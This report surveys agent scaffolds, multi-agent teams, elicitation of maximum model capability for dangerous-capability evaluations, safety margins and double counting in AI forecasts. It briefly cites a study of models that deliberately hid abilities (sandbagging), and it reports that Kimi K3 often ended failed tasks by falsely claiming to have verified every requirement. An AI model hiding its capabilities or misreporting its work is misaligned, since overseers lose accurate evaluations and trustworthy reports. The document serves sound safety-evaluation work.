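METR (2026) ran a more controlled comparison, published on 13 February. It measured each agent's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the agent completes half the time. It compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell:

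| Model | METR's scaffold | Commercial agent | Resamples in which the commercial agent did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

A figure near 50% means no sign of a difference, and 14.5% is weak evidence for METR's own scaffold but is not statistically significant. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe adds an adviser before each action and several raters that choose among proposed actions.

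METR also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the preliminary result. But commercial agents mainly serve people who check in on the work, and METR's tasks involve no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help anyway. METR concludes only that the choice of scaffold doesn't make a huge difference, so it may still make a moderate one.

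METR tested two models, each in a different pair of scaffolds, so the published comparison can't show whether a scaffold's effect depends on the model. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. If those results hold up, METR compared each commercial agent with the better of METR's own two scaffolds for that model.

The October grid matches METR's finding that a developer's own agent isn't always best for its model. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 5 its highest score on two of the three sets of tasks, but OpenHands beat it by 8 points on the third, Terminal-Bench. Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its highest score.

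Training may reduce these differences. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's report on its own model, says that performance stayed robust across several scaffolds and attributes this to training data with varied tools and formats. There may still be a limit to how much of a scaffold's work a model can learn to do alone. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model that can carry out every step of a scaffold's procedure may still be unable to represent the whole computation by itself.

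### One agent or several

Some scaffolds divide the work among several agents, usually copies of one model with different instructions. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs. A centralised team has a coordinator, a decentralised team discusses the problem, and a hybrid team combines the two.

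The first version appeared in December 2025. It covered 180 configurations, the number that Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, gave in a January summary. The revised version has 260, with up to nine models on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
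| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Financial analysis splits naturally into parts, such as company filings and news, which agents can research at the same time. Crafting an item is a short series of steps that depend on each other. When a team of agents divided this work, one looked up a recipe and another checked an inventory that every agent could already see.

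All versions had the same total budget, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The study therefore measures the effect of dividing a small budget. Giving each extra agent its own budget might work better. The independent teams were also at a disadvantage, because the program joined their outputs without voting on or comparing them.

Kim and colleagues report that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They base this figure on a regression in which the benefit of extra agents falls as the single-agent score rises (coefficient −0.236, 95% interval −0.396 to −0.076). The predicted benefit reaches zero when the single-agent score is 0.17 standard deviations above its mean. That mean is about 46%, judging by the benchmark averages, so the threshold from the formula seems to be slightly above 46%.

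The evidence for any general threshold is thin, so the exact number matters little. The table has exceptions on both sides of the threshold. The best team gained on Workbench, where a single agent scored 62.9%, while a centralised team lost more than 6 points on Terminal-Bench, where a single agent scored 34.4%. The clearest gain was in finance and the clearest loss was in crafting, but these tasks also differ in how easily agents can divide the work.

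The regression treats 260 configurations as separate observations, although they come from only six benchmarks. After allowing for this, Kim and colleagues no longer treat the interaction as confirmed. They argue that the saturation finding still holds because the coefficient for the single-agent score remains significant. But that coefficient is positive, so it mainly shows that teams also do better on tasks that are easier for a single agent.

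*PACE* (November 2026) similarly objects that baseline accuracy was not assigned at random, so it varies along with the benchmark and the model family. The paper accepts 45% as a description of the study's averages but not as a cause of the losses.

It also shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose discussion corrects a share r of wrong answers and spoils a share s of right ones. If one agent is right with probability p, discussion changes accuracy by

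(1 − p)r − ps,

which is zero when p = r / (r + s). If discussion corrects 8.2% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, the threshold is 45%. At a baseline of 30%, discussion would add 2.7 points, and at 60% it would remove 2.7. *PACE* chose the ratio of the two rates to match the reported threshold, and warns that the match isn't evidence for the model. Still, the formula implies that better checking would raise the threshold by preventing agents from abandoning right answers.

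Many reported team gains may be noise. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) ran supposedly equivalent setups repeatedly and found differences ranging from −3 to +18 points. The reported gains for eight of ten recent multi-agent designs fell within or below that range. The benefit can also depend on the model. In Starace's grid, a team of a planner, an actor and a rater beat ReAct at the harder level with Anthropic's models, but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5.

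Token figures for teams of agents also need careful reading. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents on web development tasks. Total token use kept rising beyond eight, so a smaller team may still use fewer tokens overall. The finding doesn't concern accuracy.

### Do different limits explain the conflicting results?

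On the bottleneck account, a scaffold helps only when it removes something holding the model back. This could explain why memory mattered so much on ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to build up knowledge over a long game. On Terminal-Bench, openJiuwen compressed Kimi K3's context in only one of 63 tasks, so better compression could hardly have raised the score.

How well a model uses its context may also affect whether a team of agents helps. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with five kinds of team, giving each the same number of reasoning tokens. The single agent matched or beat the teams unless its ability to use its context was degraded enough. Dividing a task among agents may therefore partly compensate for poor use of context, and help less with models that handle long contexts well.

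A model's poor checking of its own work is harder for a scaffold to fix. Kimi K3 failed 45 Terminal-Bench tasks in openJiuwen, and in 35 of them it finished with a report claiming that it had verified every requirement. The scaffold prompts the model to check its work again before finishing, but this prompt didn't decide the outcome in any pair of runs that Li and colleagues read. In one task, the model had to reproduce a game console's video output exactly. It compared frame 60 of its simulation with frame 40 of the console's output, found no difference and declared success. When it checked again, it used the same faulty comparison.

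Explanations like these are easy to fit after the results are in. A stronger test would change one suspected limit within a grid. For example, researchers could add a default time limit to PI's commands and run Claude and GPT again. If hung commands caused the reversal between the two models, most of the 38-point interaction should disappear. Builders can start with less work by logging how often each feature of a scaffold runs. A feature that ran in only one task out of 63 can't be responsible for a ten-point difference.

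## Estimating the most a model could do

A builder can stop at a combination of enhancements that works well enough, but someone judging whether a model is dangerous has to estimate how well it could do with the best combination anyone is likely to find, including people with more time, better tools or access to the weights. Researchers use the term *elicitation* for getting a model to perform as well as it can. No search can rule out a better combination, so an estimate of the maximum combines a measured score with a judgment about how much the search missed.

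### Searching on some tasks and scoring on others

The evaluator tries prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning on development tasks, then measures the strongest combination's score on test tasks that weren't used to choose it. Adding one technique at a time is a reasonable way to search, as long as the evaluator also tries pairs that may depend on each other, such as repeated sampling and a verifier.

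Guidelines from METR (2024) recommend sorting the remaining failures by how easily someone else could fix them:

| Kind of failure | Example | What to do on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the development tasks and count what remains as failures |

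The evaluator works on the development tasks until no spurious failures remain and they have tried to address every major cause of failure. If new causes keep appearing, the evaluator can stop after the top five.

These rules keep a trivial fault from making a model look safe, but they also mean counting some failed runs as successes. METR warns that the result will be too high if evaluators treat real failures as spurious. Reporting both figures would be clearer, for example 55 tasks solved as run and 61 after corrections. METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. It suggests checking the result by asking another team to beat the score.

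The uncorrected score is a lower bound on what the model can do on those tasks, because the model has already done that well. It is a less precise estimate of how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind. If the model solves 55 of 100 tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 45% to 65%.

### Coverage and its limits

A model's coverage, the share of problems it solves at least once over many attempts, is one sign of how far it could exceed its measured score. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) measured coverage on 290 difficult mathematics problems. The answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are rare.

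| Attempts per problem | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not tested |

The first doubling of GPT-5's attempts added 5.4 points, and each later doubling added less, down to 1.5 for the last. Epoch AI extended this pattern and guessed that GPT-5's coverage would level off below 50%. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

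That is decent evidence that GPT-5 had few easy problems left to find, but 132 failures in a row don't show that it can't solve a problem, because its chance of success could still be about 2% per attempt.

Coverage also applies only to the configuration tested. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system in Epoch AI's collection had solved. In a single attempt it did slightly worse than GPT-5, so an evaluator who compared only single attempts would have missed what it added. Epoch AI attributes the extra solutions to web search. This is plausible because some of the problems depend on obscure results that a model could look up, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

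For some purposes coverage is too high an estimate, because someone has to recognise the right answer among the attempts. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends allowing many attempts when they are relevant to the threat, and gives coding as an example. Someone who can run a program and see whether it works can use 100 attempts. When a person gets only one chance to act on a model's advice, a majority vote or another realistic way of choosing an answer would be a better test than coverage.

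### What a union of configurations shows

An evaluator can also count the tasks that at least one configuration solves. Suppose three configurations solve 45, 50 and 48 of 100 test tasks, and a stack that combines all three solves 55. Together, the three separate runs solve 63 different tasks.

| Result | What an evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|
| 50 | The best of the three configurations solves about half of such tasks. The figure is slightly too high if the evaluator picked that configuration because of this score. |
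| 55 | The model can do at least this well on these tasks with a single system. |
| 63 | The three configurations could together solve this many, if something chose the right answer for every task. |

The stack must have failed at least 8 tasks that one of its ingredients had solved. If it also solved 3 tasks that none of the ingredients had solved, then it failed 11 that they had, and the four runs together would have solved 66. The failed tasks are a good place to look for interference, since the model has already solved them in another run.

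The configurations mostly succeed on the same tasks, since their union would cover about 86, rather than 63, if their successes were independent. This overlap is expected when some tasks are much easier than others.

Some of the gap between 50 and 63 may come from repeated runs rather than from differences between the configurations. Suppose the best configuration always solves 40 of the tasks, solves each of another 20 half the time and never solves the rest. It will average 50 in one run, but three runs together will solve between 57 and 58 tasks on average. Only the remaining five or six of the 63 would then be evidence that the other configurations contribute something new.

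In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 very hard problems in its web app and 6 in Epoch AI's own scaffold. Four of these were the same, so the two runs solved 8 different problems in total. Without a second run in the same setup, we can't tell whether the two additional problems came from the change in scaffold or from the extra attempt.

The 37 tasks that no configuration solved aren't necessarily impossible either. If each of the three configurations has a 30% chance of solving a task, all three will still fail about a third of the time.

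Epoch AI tried to estimate the share of problems that many more runs could solve between them. Its 127 runs of various models together solved 57% of the 290 easier FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI had sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 solved problems were solved in at least two of them. It then added 7 percentage points for further attempts by GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for further attempts by all other models, assuming that none of these gains overlapped. Epoch AI describes the resulting cap of 70% as guesswork, and it applied only to the models of October 2025. Newer models have since solved nearly all of the harder Tier 4 problems.

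### Estimating what the search hasn't found

An evaluator can also get evidence from the search itself by plotting the best score against the effort spent. Using tasks kept separate from both the development and the final test tasks prevents lucky picks from inflating the curve. If the score is 40% after 10 hours, 48% after 20, 53% after 40 and 55% after 80, each doubling of effort adds less than the one before.

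In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a numerical estimate for prompts. They broke prompts into *units*, short pieces of text that reliably improve a model's results, and collected units from the web, a language model and an existing prompt optimiser. They then applied capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the size of animal populations. The more often a search turns up units it has already found, the fewer probably remain.

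Their formula for the total number of units is

S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)),

where S is the number found so far, f₁ is the number found exactly once and f₂ is the number found exactly twice. Suppose a search has found 60 units, 20 of them once and 9 of them twice. The estimate of the number still missing is 20 × 19 / 20, or 19, for a total of 79. The researchers then fitted a curve to the score as units accumulate and extended it from the 60 known units to the estimated 79.

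This worked well over short distances. When Spangher and colleagues predicted scores eight units ahead of the data, the median error was about 0.02. On four of six benchmarks, extending the curve by 50 units, or without limit, changed the estimate by no more than 0.01.

The estimate covers only what the same search would eventually find, which excludes changes of tone or persona, tools and fine-tuning. Spangher and colleagues fitted only curves that level off, so the levelling off isn't a finding. They also tried and failed to estimate how valuable a rare undiscovered unit might be. When they removed some of their sources of units, the score barely fell. They point out that this could mean the search had found nearly everything, or that all the sources produced similar units.

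They also report that units rarely gain more together than separately, which suggests that synergy between pieces of a prompt is uncommon. But the search had already discarded units that didn't help on average across prompts, so a unit that works only with one other unit could have been dropped before the two were tested together.

When scores stop improving, the evaluators may have run out of ideas before reaching the model's limit. On ARC-AGI-3, a team that spent months improving GPT-5.6 Sol's prompts in the original harness might have seen its gains shrink to nothing and concluded that Sol was near its limit, even though two memory settings were limiting its score.

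### Fine-tuning on similar tasks

Fine-tuning can reveal an ability that prompting doesn't. If training on a few hundred similar tasks raises the test score sharply, the earlier score was well below what the model could do. If the score hardly changes, the training data may have been poor or the training too short, so the fine-tuned score isn't an upper bound either.

Fine-tuning can teach a model something new as well as reveal what it already knew, so the result needs some interpretation. Whether the new skill should count depends on who might misuse the model, because people who have the weights can run the same training, while people who can only send prompts can't.

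*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting did not reliably bring out abilities that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model, while training on a single correct demonstration restored full performance. Abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover, but the result is a good reason to try fine-tuning before concluding that a model can't do a task.

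### How much extra work added to GPT-4

METR measured the effect of elicitation directly in March 2024. It tested GPT-4 agents on 195 tasks, including simple programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. It used none of these tasks while developing the agents.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's post-training | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
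| June 2023 release | METR's best | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold. METR's tools, prompts and trained selection of actions added another 8 points, but this gain was not statistically significant. If the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about 0 to 16 points.

This is a cumulative ablation, so it doesn't show how much METR's scaffold would have added to the raw model. The order is still right for a safety margin, because outsiders usually start with a model that its developer has already trained to follow instructions and use tools. The 8-point gain is therefore a better guide to what outsiders might add than the 25-point gain before it.

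METR gives reasons to doubt both figures. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably made OpenAI's contribution look larger. It also chose tasks whose difficulty suited these agents, which may have inflated every difference. Other limits may have made the gains look smaller. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, and it didn't train the agent on human demonstrations. The tasks also weren't especially dangerous, and a developer may have left more room for improvement on dangerous tasks if it had no commercial reason to train for them.

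Extra tokens wouldn't have helped much, since scores had levelled off by the limit of 500,000 tokens per task. But a scaffold can easily lower scores. Versions of AutoGPT and ReAct did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model, so an evaluator who used a popular framework could have underestimated GPT-4 without knowing it.

### Three techniques and a product of 1,000

Evaluators who can't test a combination sometimes multiply published compute-equivalent gains. Suppose techniques A, B and C have CEGs of 5, 10 and 20, all measured on the same model and benchmark. Their product is 1,000. The evaluator then measures the three pairs:

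| Pair | Product of the separate CEGs | Measured CEG | Measured ÷ product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 30 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| B and C | 200 | 100 | 0.5 |

If the three enhancements don't interact further when all are present, the estimate for the full stack is 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 180.

A more cautious calculation assumes only that adding a technique to a larger set never multiplies the CEG by more than adding it to a smaller one. Adding A raises B's CEG from 10 to 30 and C's from 20 to 60, a factor of 3 each time. Adding A to B and C together should therefore raise their combined CEG from 100 to at most 300. Adding B or C last gives the same limit.

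Testing the enhancements in pairs lowers the estimate from 1,000 to between 100, the best pair's CEG, and 300, provided that the full stack causes no interference. The change is less dramatic in benchmark points. On a benchmark where each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, a CEG of 1,000 adds 30 points, 300 adds about 25, and 180 adds about 23.

One synergy would undo the reduction. If A and C depended on each other and had a joint CEG of 400 instead of 60, the first calculation would give 1,000 × 0.6 × 4 × 0.5, or 1,200. The product of the separate CEGs, 1,000, is therefore not a safe upper limit. A synergy that requires all three techniques would be worse, because testing them in pairs would not reveal it.

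With only three techniques, the evaluator should test the full stack, which is the only combination not yet tested. Ten techniques have 45 pairs but 1,024 combinations, so prediction is more appealing, but the pairwise formula can fail badly. If each technique has a CEG of 5 and each pair's combined CEG is 0.6 times the product of its two individual CEGs, the formula gives about 0.001 for the full stack, which would mean the stack makes the model far worse. When many techniques fix the same failures, the formula subtracts the shared gain again for every pair.

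Measurement error adds to the problem. The estimate for three techniques uses seven scores, including the baseline. If each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the predicted score is 5.3 points. If scores rise 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, an error of 5.3 points changes the CEG by a factor of more than 3.

### Safety margins

Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that evaluators should treat a measured capability as a lower bound, because later enhancements can only add to what a model has been shown to do. They recommended testing with the best available enhancements and then adding a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin before the model reaches a concerning level of capability.

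A developer can build such a buffer into the pass mark. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and met an evaluation's threshold if it passed half of the tasks. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The low pass mark therefore allows for someone who tries repeatedly or later finds a way to make the model more reliable.

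The alternative is to adjust the score. In an example protocol, METR (2024) sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level four times as long as the one below. The evaluator adds the success rates at all levels to get L, which corresponds to a time horizon of 4^L minutes. The evaluator then adjusts this result for further elicitation or training before comparing it with a risk threshold.

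Suppose L is 2.4, which corresponds to a horizon of 28 minutes. If the evaluator expects further elicitation to add 8 percentage points at each of five levels, L rises to 2.8 and the horizon to 49 minutes. If the evaluator expects 12 points at each level, L rises to 3.0 and the horizon to 64 minutes. METR suggested in 2024 that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, so the choice between 8 and 12 points would have decided whether this model fell below that threshold. Leading models have since gone far beyond an hour on METR's later measure, but the result for any other threshold would be just as sensitive to the expected gain.

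The estimate needs a separate allowance for sampling error. Under the METR protocol, if the 95% interval for a score includes the threshold, the evaluator should run more tests or treat the model as above the threshold.

### What the EU Code asks of developers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose systemic risks rather than to complete systems. It still says that risk assessment should account for other software that may foreseeably surround the model and the computing power available when people use it, both of which a test of the model alone would leave out.

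Developers who sign the Code must also reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, starting when they put the model on the market. The review must cover how people are likely to use the model over the following 12 months, so evaluators can sensibly forecast new enhancements over the same period.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the appendix that sets out the specific requirements on elicitation. Developers must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise the risk of underestimating what the model can do. The methods must also match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. The examples include extra computation at test time, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

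By November 2025, only three of the eight developers in that comparison had reported any such work for the models it covered. Anthropic said it gave its model five attempts at long virology questions and rewrote prompts after studying failures. OpenAI reported 12 attempts at some cybersecurity challenges. Google DeepMind's machine-learning tests used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total either way. The institute found nothing on elicitation from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, though they may have done unpublished work.

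Even the fuller reports are incomplete. OpenAI said that it applied special training, scaffolds and prompts where relevant, but its report on GPT-5 didn't specify which of these were used in each evaluation. Without knowing which techniques the developer combined, readers can't judge whether a new one would overlap with them.

A template safety framework from METR (2025), which draws on the Code, requires state-of-the-art elicitation and, separately, "appropriate safety margins". Developers still have to decide how large a margin is appropriate.

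### How large a margin?

The argument for a large margin is that some mistakes can't be reversed. A developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them, and outsiders need to find only one synergy that the evaluators missed. Sol's 25-point gain from two settings shows that a simple fault can hide more ability than months of ordinary improvement would add.

The argument against multiplying gains is that the product can make almost any model look dangerous. Published CEGs usually come from bare models, so a margin built from their product would double-count many gains that the evaluator's stack already includes. Such a margin could also lead a developer to restrict a harmless model, and if every model fails the test, it can't distinguish between them.

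The evidence favors basing the margin on how much new techniques add to a strong stack, measured in the test's own units. Suppose a model's best combination scores 55%, and the evaluators consider 75% dangerous. If recent additions to similar stacks have gained about 8 points, the expected score after more work is 63%. The evaluators should also work through a bad case, such as a missed fault that would add 25 points if fixed, taking the model to 80%. Both gains come from other tests, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

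How the developer should handle that gap depends on how much control it keeps over the model. Davidson and colleagues note that a developer can manage with a smaller buffer if it monitors how people use the model and can stop risky enhancements. A company that offers the model only through its own service could therefore plan for 63%, watch for new techniques and test again when one appears, but a company about to publish the weights should plan for 80%. In either case, another week looking for spurious failures may be more useful than a finer calculation of the margin, because finding the fault would let the developer measure the 25 points instead of guessing them.

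## Using combined gains in forecasts without counting them twice

Forecasts of AI progress cover several generations of models, while a safety margin covers what people might add to one. Forecasters often add up gains in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. If training compute grows a hundredfold and better algorithms make each unit of compute ten times as useful, forecasters say that *effective compute* has grown by 2 + 1 = 3 OOMs. Adding OOMs is the same as multiplying factors, so it assumes that each gain is as large in combination as it was when measured separately.

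### Aschenbrenner's count

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, an influential 2024 forecast from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. He expected another 3 to 6 OOMs of effective compute in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5.

Aschenbrenner then added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has. His examples include chain-of-thought prompting, tools, scaffolds and training on human feedback, most of which Davidson and colleagues would call post-training enhancements. He admits these gains are hard to put on the same scale as compute and leaves them off his graph of effective compute, but he judges them to be roughly as large as the other two sources.

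He suggests a number for one case, in which models could think productively for millions of tokens instead of hundreds. That would be 4 OOMs more computation per problem, which he says might be worth 3 OOMs of pre-training. He bases this on the board game Hex, where 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking could replace 1 OOM of training. Adding this 3 to the earlier 5 would give a forecast of 8 OOMs, but that may count some gains twice. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) describes the whole breakdown as multiplicative, with the unhobbling gains adding more.

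To get a total of 8, we would have to assume that thinking for longer helps a 2027 model as much as it would have helped GPT-4. Adding the other unhobbling gains would also mean assuming that they don't overlap, but Aschenbrenner describes scaffolding as an extension of chain of thought. The gains are also measured in different ways. He credits chain-of-thought prompting with more than a tenfold gain on maths and reasoning, and training on human feedback with more than a hundredfold gain in human raters' preferences, so combining them doesn't give a model a thousandfold gain on either measure.

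### The same gain under two headings

Double counting often starts when developers train a model to do what users previously got from a prompt. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning training lets a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. Multiplying this tenfold gain by Aschenbrenner's tenfold gain for chain-of-thought prompting gives a hundredfold gain. That figure could be right if the comparison models already reasoned step by step. If they answered directly, the gain from reasoning training includes much of the gain from the prompt. Either way, a forecaster shouldn't apply the prompt's full gain to a model with reasoning training, since the prompt improves such models little.

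Estimates of algorithmic progress can also include gains from post-training that the headline figure doesn't show separately. Researchers often compare released models to measure how fast the training compute needed for a given score falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects four such studies, whose central estimates run from 3× to about 20× a year. Three of them include some gains from post-training, because the models they compare had already been through it. Multiplying one of those estimates by a separate figure for post-training would count part of the gain twice.

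The article's own best guess is 10× a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. Over four years, that range would compound to between 1.2 and 6.8 OOMs. The error from double-counting one technique is small by comparison, but double-counting always makes the forecast too high, so the errors won't average out over many techniques.

Aschenbrenner's essay may contain some slight double counting. To illustrate algorithmic efficiency, he notes that the cost of scoring 50% on MATH fell almost a thousandfold in two years. Under unhobbling, he lists better post-training that raised GPT-4's MATH score from about 50% to 72%. Such post-training also lets a smaller, cheaper model reach 50%, so some of the same progress is probably counted under both. However, his estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year rests mainly on other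 evidence.

Compute can also be counted twice. In *distillation*, developers train a small model on a larger model's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute. Epoch AI points out that researchers typically count only the small model's compute. But the apparent saving depends on the larger model's training, which the forecaster may already have counted under growth in compute.

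Developers may use some of a gain to save compute, so it is also a mistake to assume that all of it will go into building a stronger model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because improving the post-training of a smaller model gave better returns. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. If training compute had grown by 0.5 OOMs a year, they would have used about 18 times as much as GPT-4. Adding that full trend to the full gain from reasoning training would have overstated the effective compute of those models at least sixfold. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

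### A trend in the enhancements themselves

Davidson and colleagues suggested tracking how the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of the best enhancements grows over time, so that forecasters could compare it with the growth in compute. Lifland and colleagues tried this in their write-up for SaferAI, extending the 2023 estimates into a trend. They called the resulting rates very rough and warned that the work involved a lot of guesswork, not all of it well justified. They mainly concluded that they needed better data, especially on how well enhancements combine.

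New enhancements often replace old ones, so a forecast can count the old gain twice. Davidson and colleagues describe a verifier trained on human judgments of each step in a solution, rather than only on whether the final answer was right. They estimate its CEG at about 8, measured against the older kind of verifier. Only that gain belongs in a trend that already includes the older verifier. A CEG measured against a model with no verifier would also include the older verifier's gain.

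Some enhancements may also be one-time gains. Davidson and colleagues put majority voting in this group, since there may not be a much better way to choose among answers. Forecasters who extend a trend line from the first few years of enhancements would be assuming that researchers keep finding others as good.

### A tenfold gain that shrinks to twofold

Suppose a prompting technique improved last year's model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. The developer trained this year's model to do most of what the technique did, so the technique now helps only as much as a twofold increase would. Without the technique, this year's model performs as well as last year's would have with 50 times the training compute. The table gives effective compute, with last year's model without the technique set to 1.

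| | Last year | This year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the technique | 1 | 50 | 50× |
| With the technique | 10 | 100 | 10× |

A forecaster who multiplies 50 by the published tenfold gain gets 500, five times the true figure of 100. That is an error of 0.7 OOMs, or 7 points on a benchmark where each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. Making the same mistake with four techniques that don't otherwise interact would overstate effective compute 625-fold, or by 2.8 OOMs, which is more than half of the 5 OOMs in Aschenbrenner's best guess.

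A forecast that uses the correct twofold gain can still overstate growth. If it assumes that the bare model improves another 50-fold next year and the technique still gives a twofold gain, it predicts 5,000. But the bare model improved 50-fold partly because it absorbed most of the technique, which can happen only once. The complete system improved tenfold, and another tenfold improvement would bring it to 1,000.

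Forecasts can also be too low, because some techniques become more useful as models improve. Davidson and colleagues note that chain-of-thought prompting helped larger models more, and that small versions of Toolformer had trouble learning to use tools. A forecaster who relied on tests of small models would have underestimated how much these techniques help larger ones.

### A comparison from pre-training

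Researchers have studied combined gains more closely in pre-training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or 4.3 OOMs. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that total from the gains of individual changes. All the changes they tested on small models gave a combined gain of only 7.9×, or 0.9 OOMs. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only part of their network at a time brought the total to about 76×, which still left a gap of about 290×.

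They then trained models of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 closed most of the gap:

| Source of the gain | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 352 | 2.5 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Not explained | 6.5 | 0.8 |
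| **Original estimate** | **22,000** | **4.3** |

The first two changes account for 88% of the orders of magnitude that the reconstruction explains, and both become more valuable as training runs grow. Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new algorithms may therefore have come from using these two changes at larger scale.

Growth in compute can therefore appear again as algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who keeps using one modern design while compute follows its historical trend. The design's efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, or 0.2 OOMs, without any new invention, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. If a forecaster adds those 0.2 OOMs to the growth in compute and then reads the expected score off a curve fitted to recent Transformers, the forecast counts the benefit twice,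 because that curve already reflects how well Transformers scale. This part of algorithmic progress would also stop if compute stopped growing.

The reconstruction depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest experiments used less than a thousandth of the compute of a 2023 training run. Changing the gap between the Transformer's and the LSTM's scaling exponents by 25% moves the reconstructed total from about 3,360× to between 485× and 35,860×. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found little sign that these exponents had changed, though Epoch AI doubts that studies of released models have enough good data to detect such changes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls scale-dependent algorithms weak evidence that past progress is an invalid guide to future progress.

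### Did the separate gains multiply?

Multiplying the separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured would overstate the combined gain almost threefold. Nearly all of this gap comes from four changes made to Transformers after 2017. Their separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but the four changes together produced a gain of only 1.33×.

That isn't necessarily overlap. Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern model and put back one old component at a time, so they measured the loss from removing each improvement, not the gain from adding it alone. If two improvements depend on each other, removing either one loses the benefit of both, and multiplying the two losses counts that benefit twice. They suggest something similar when they compare their test to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the original car.

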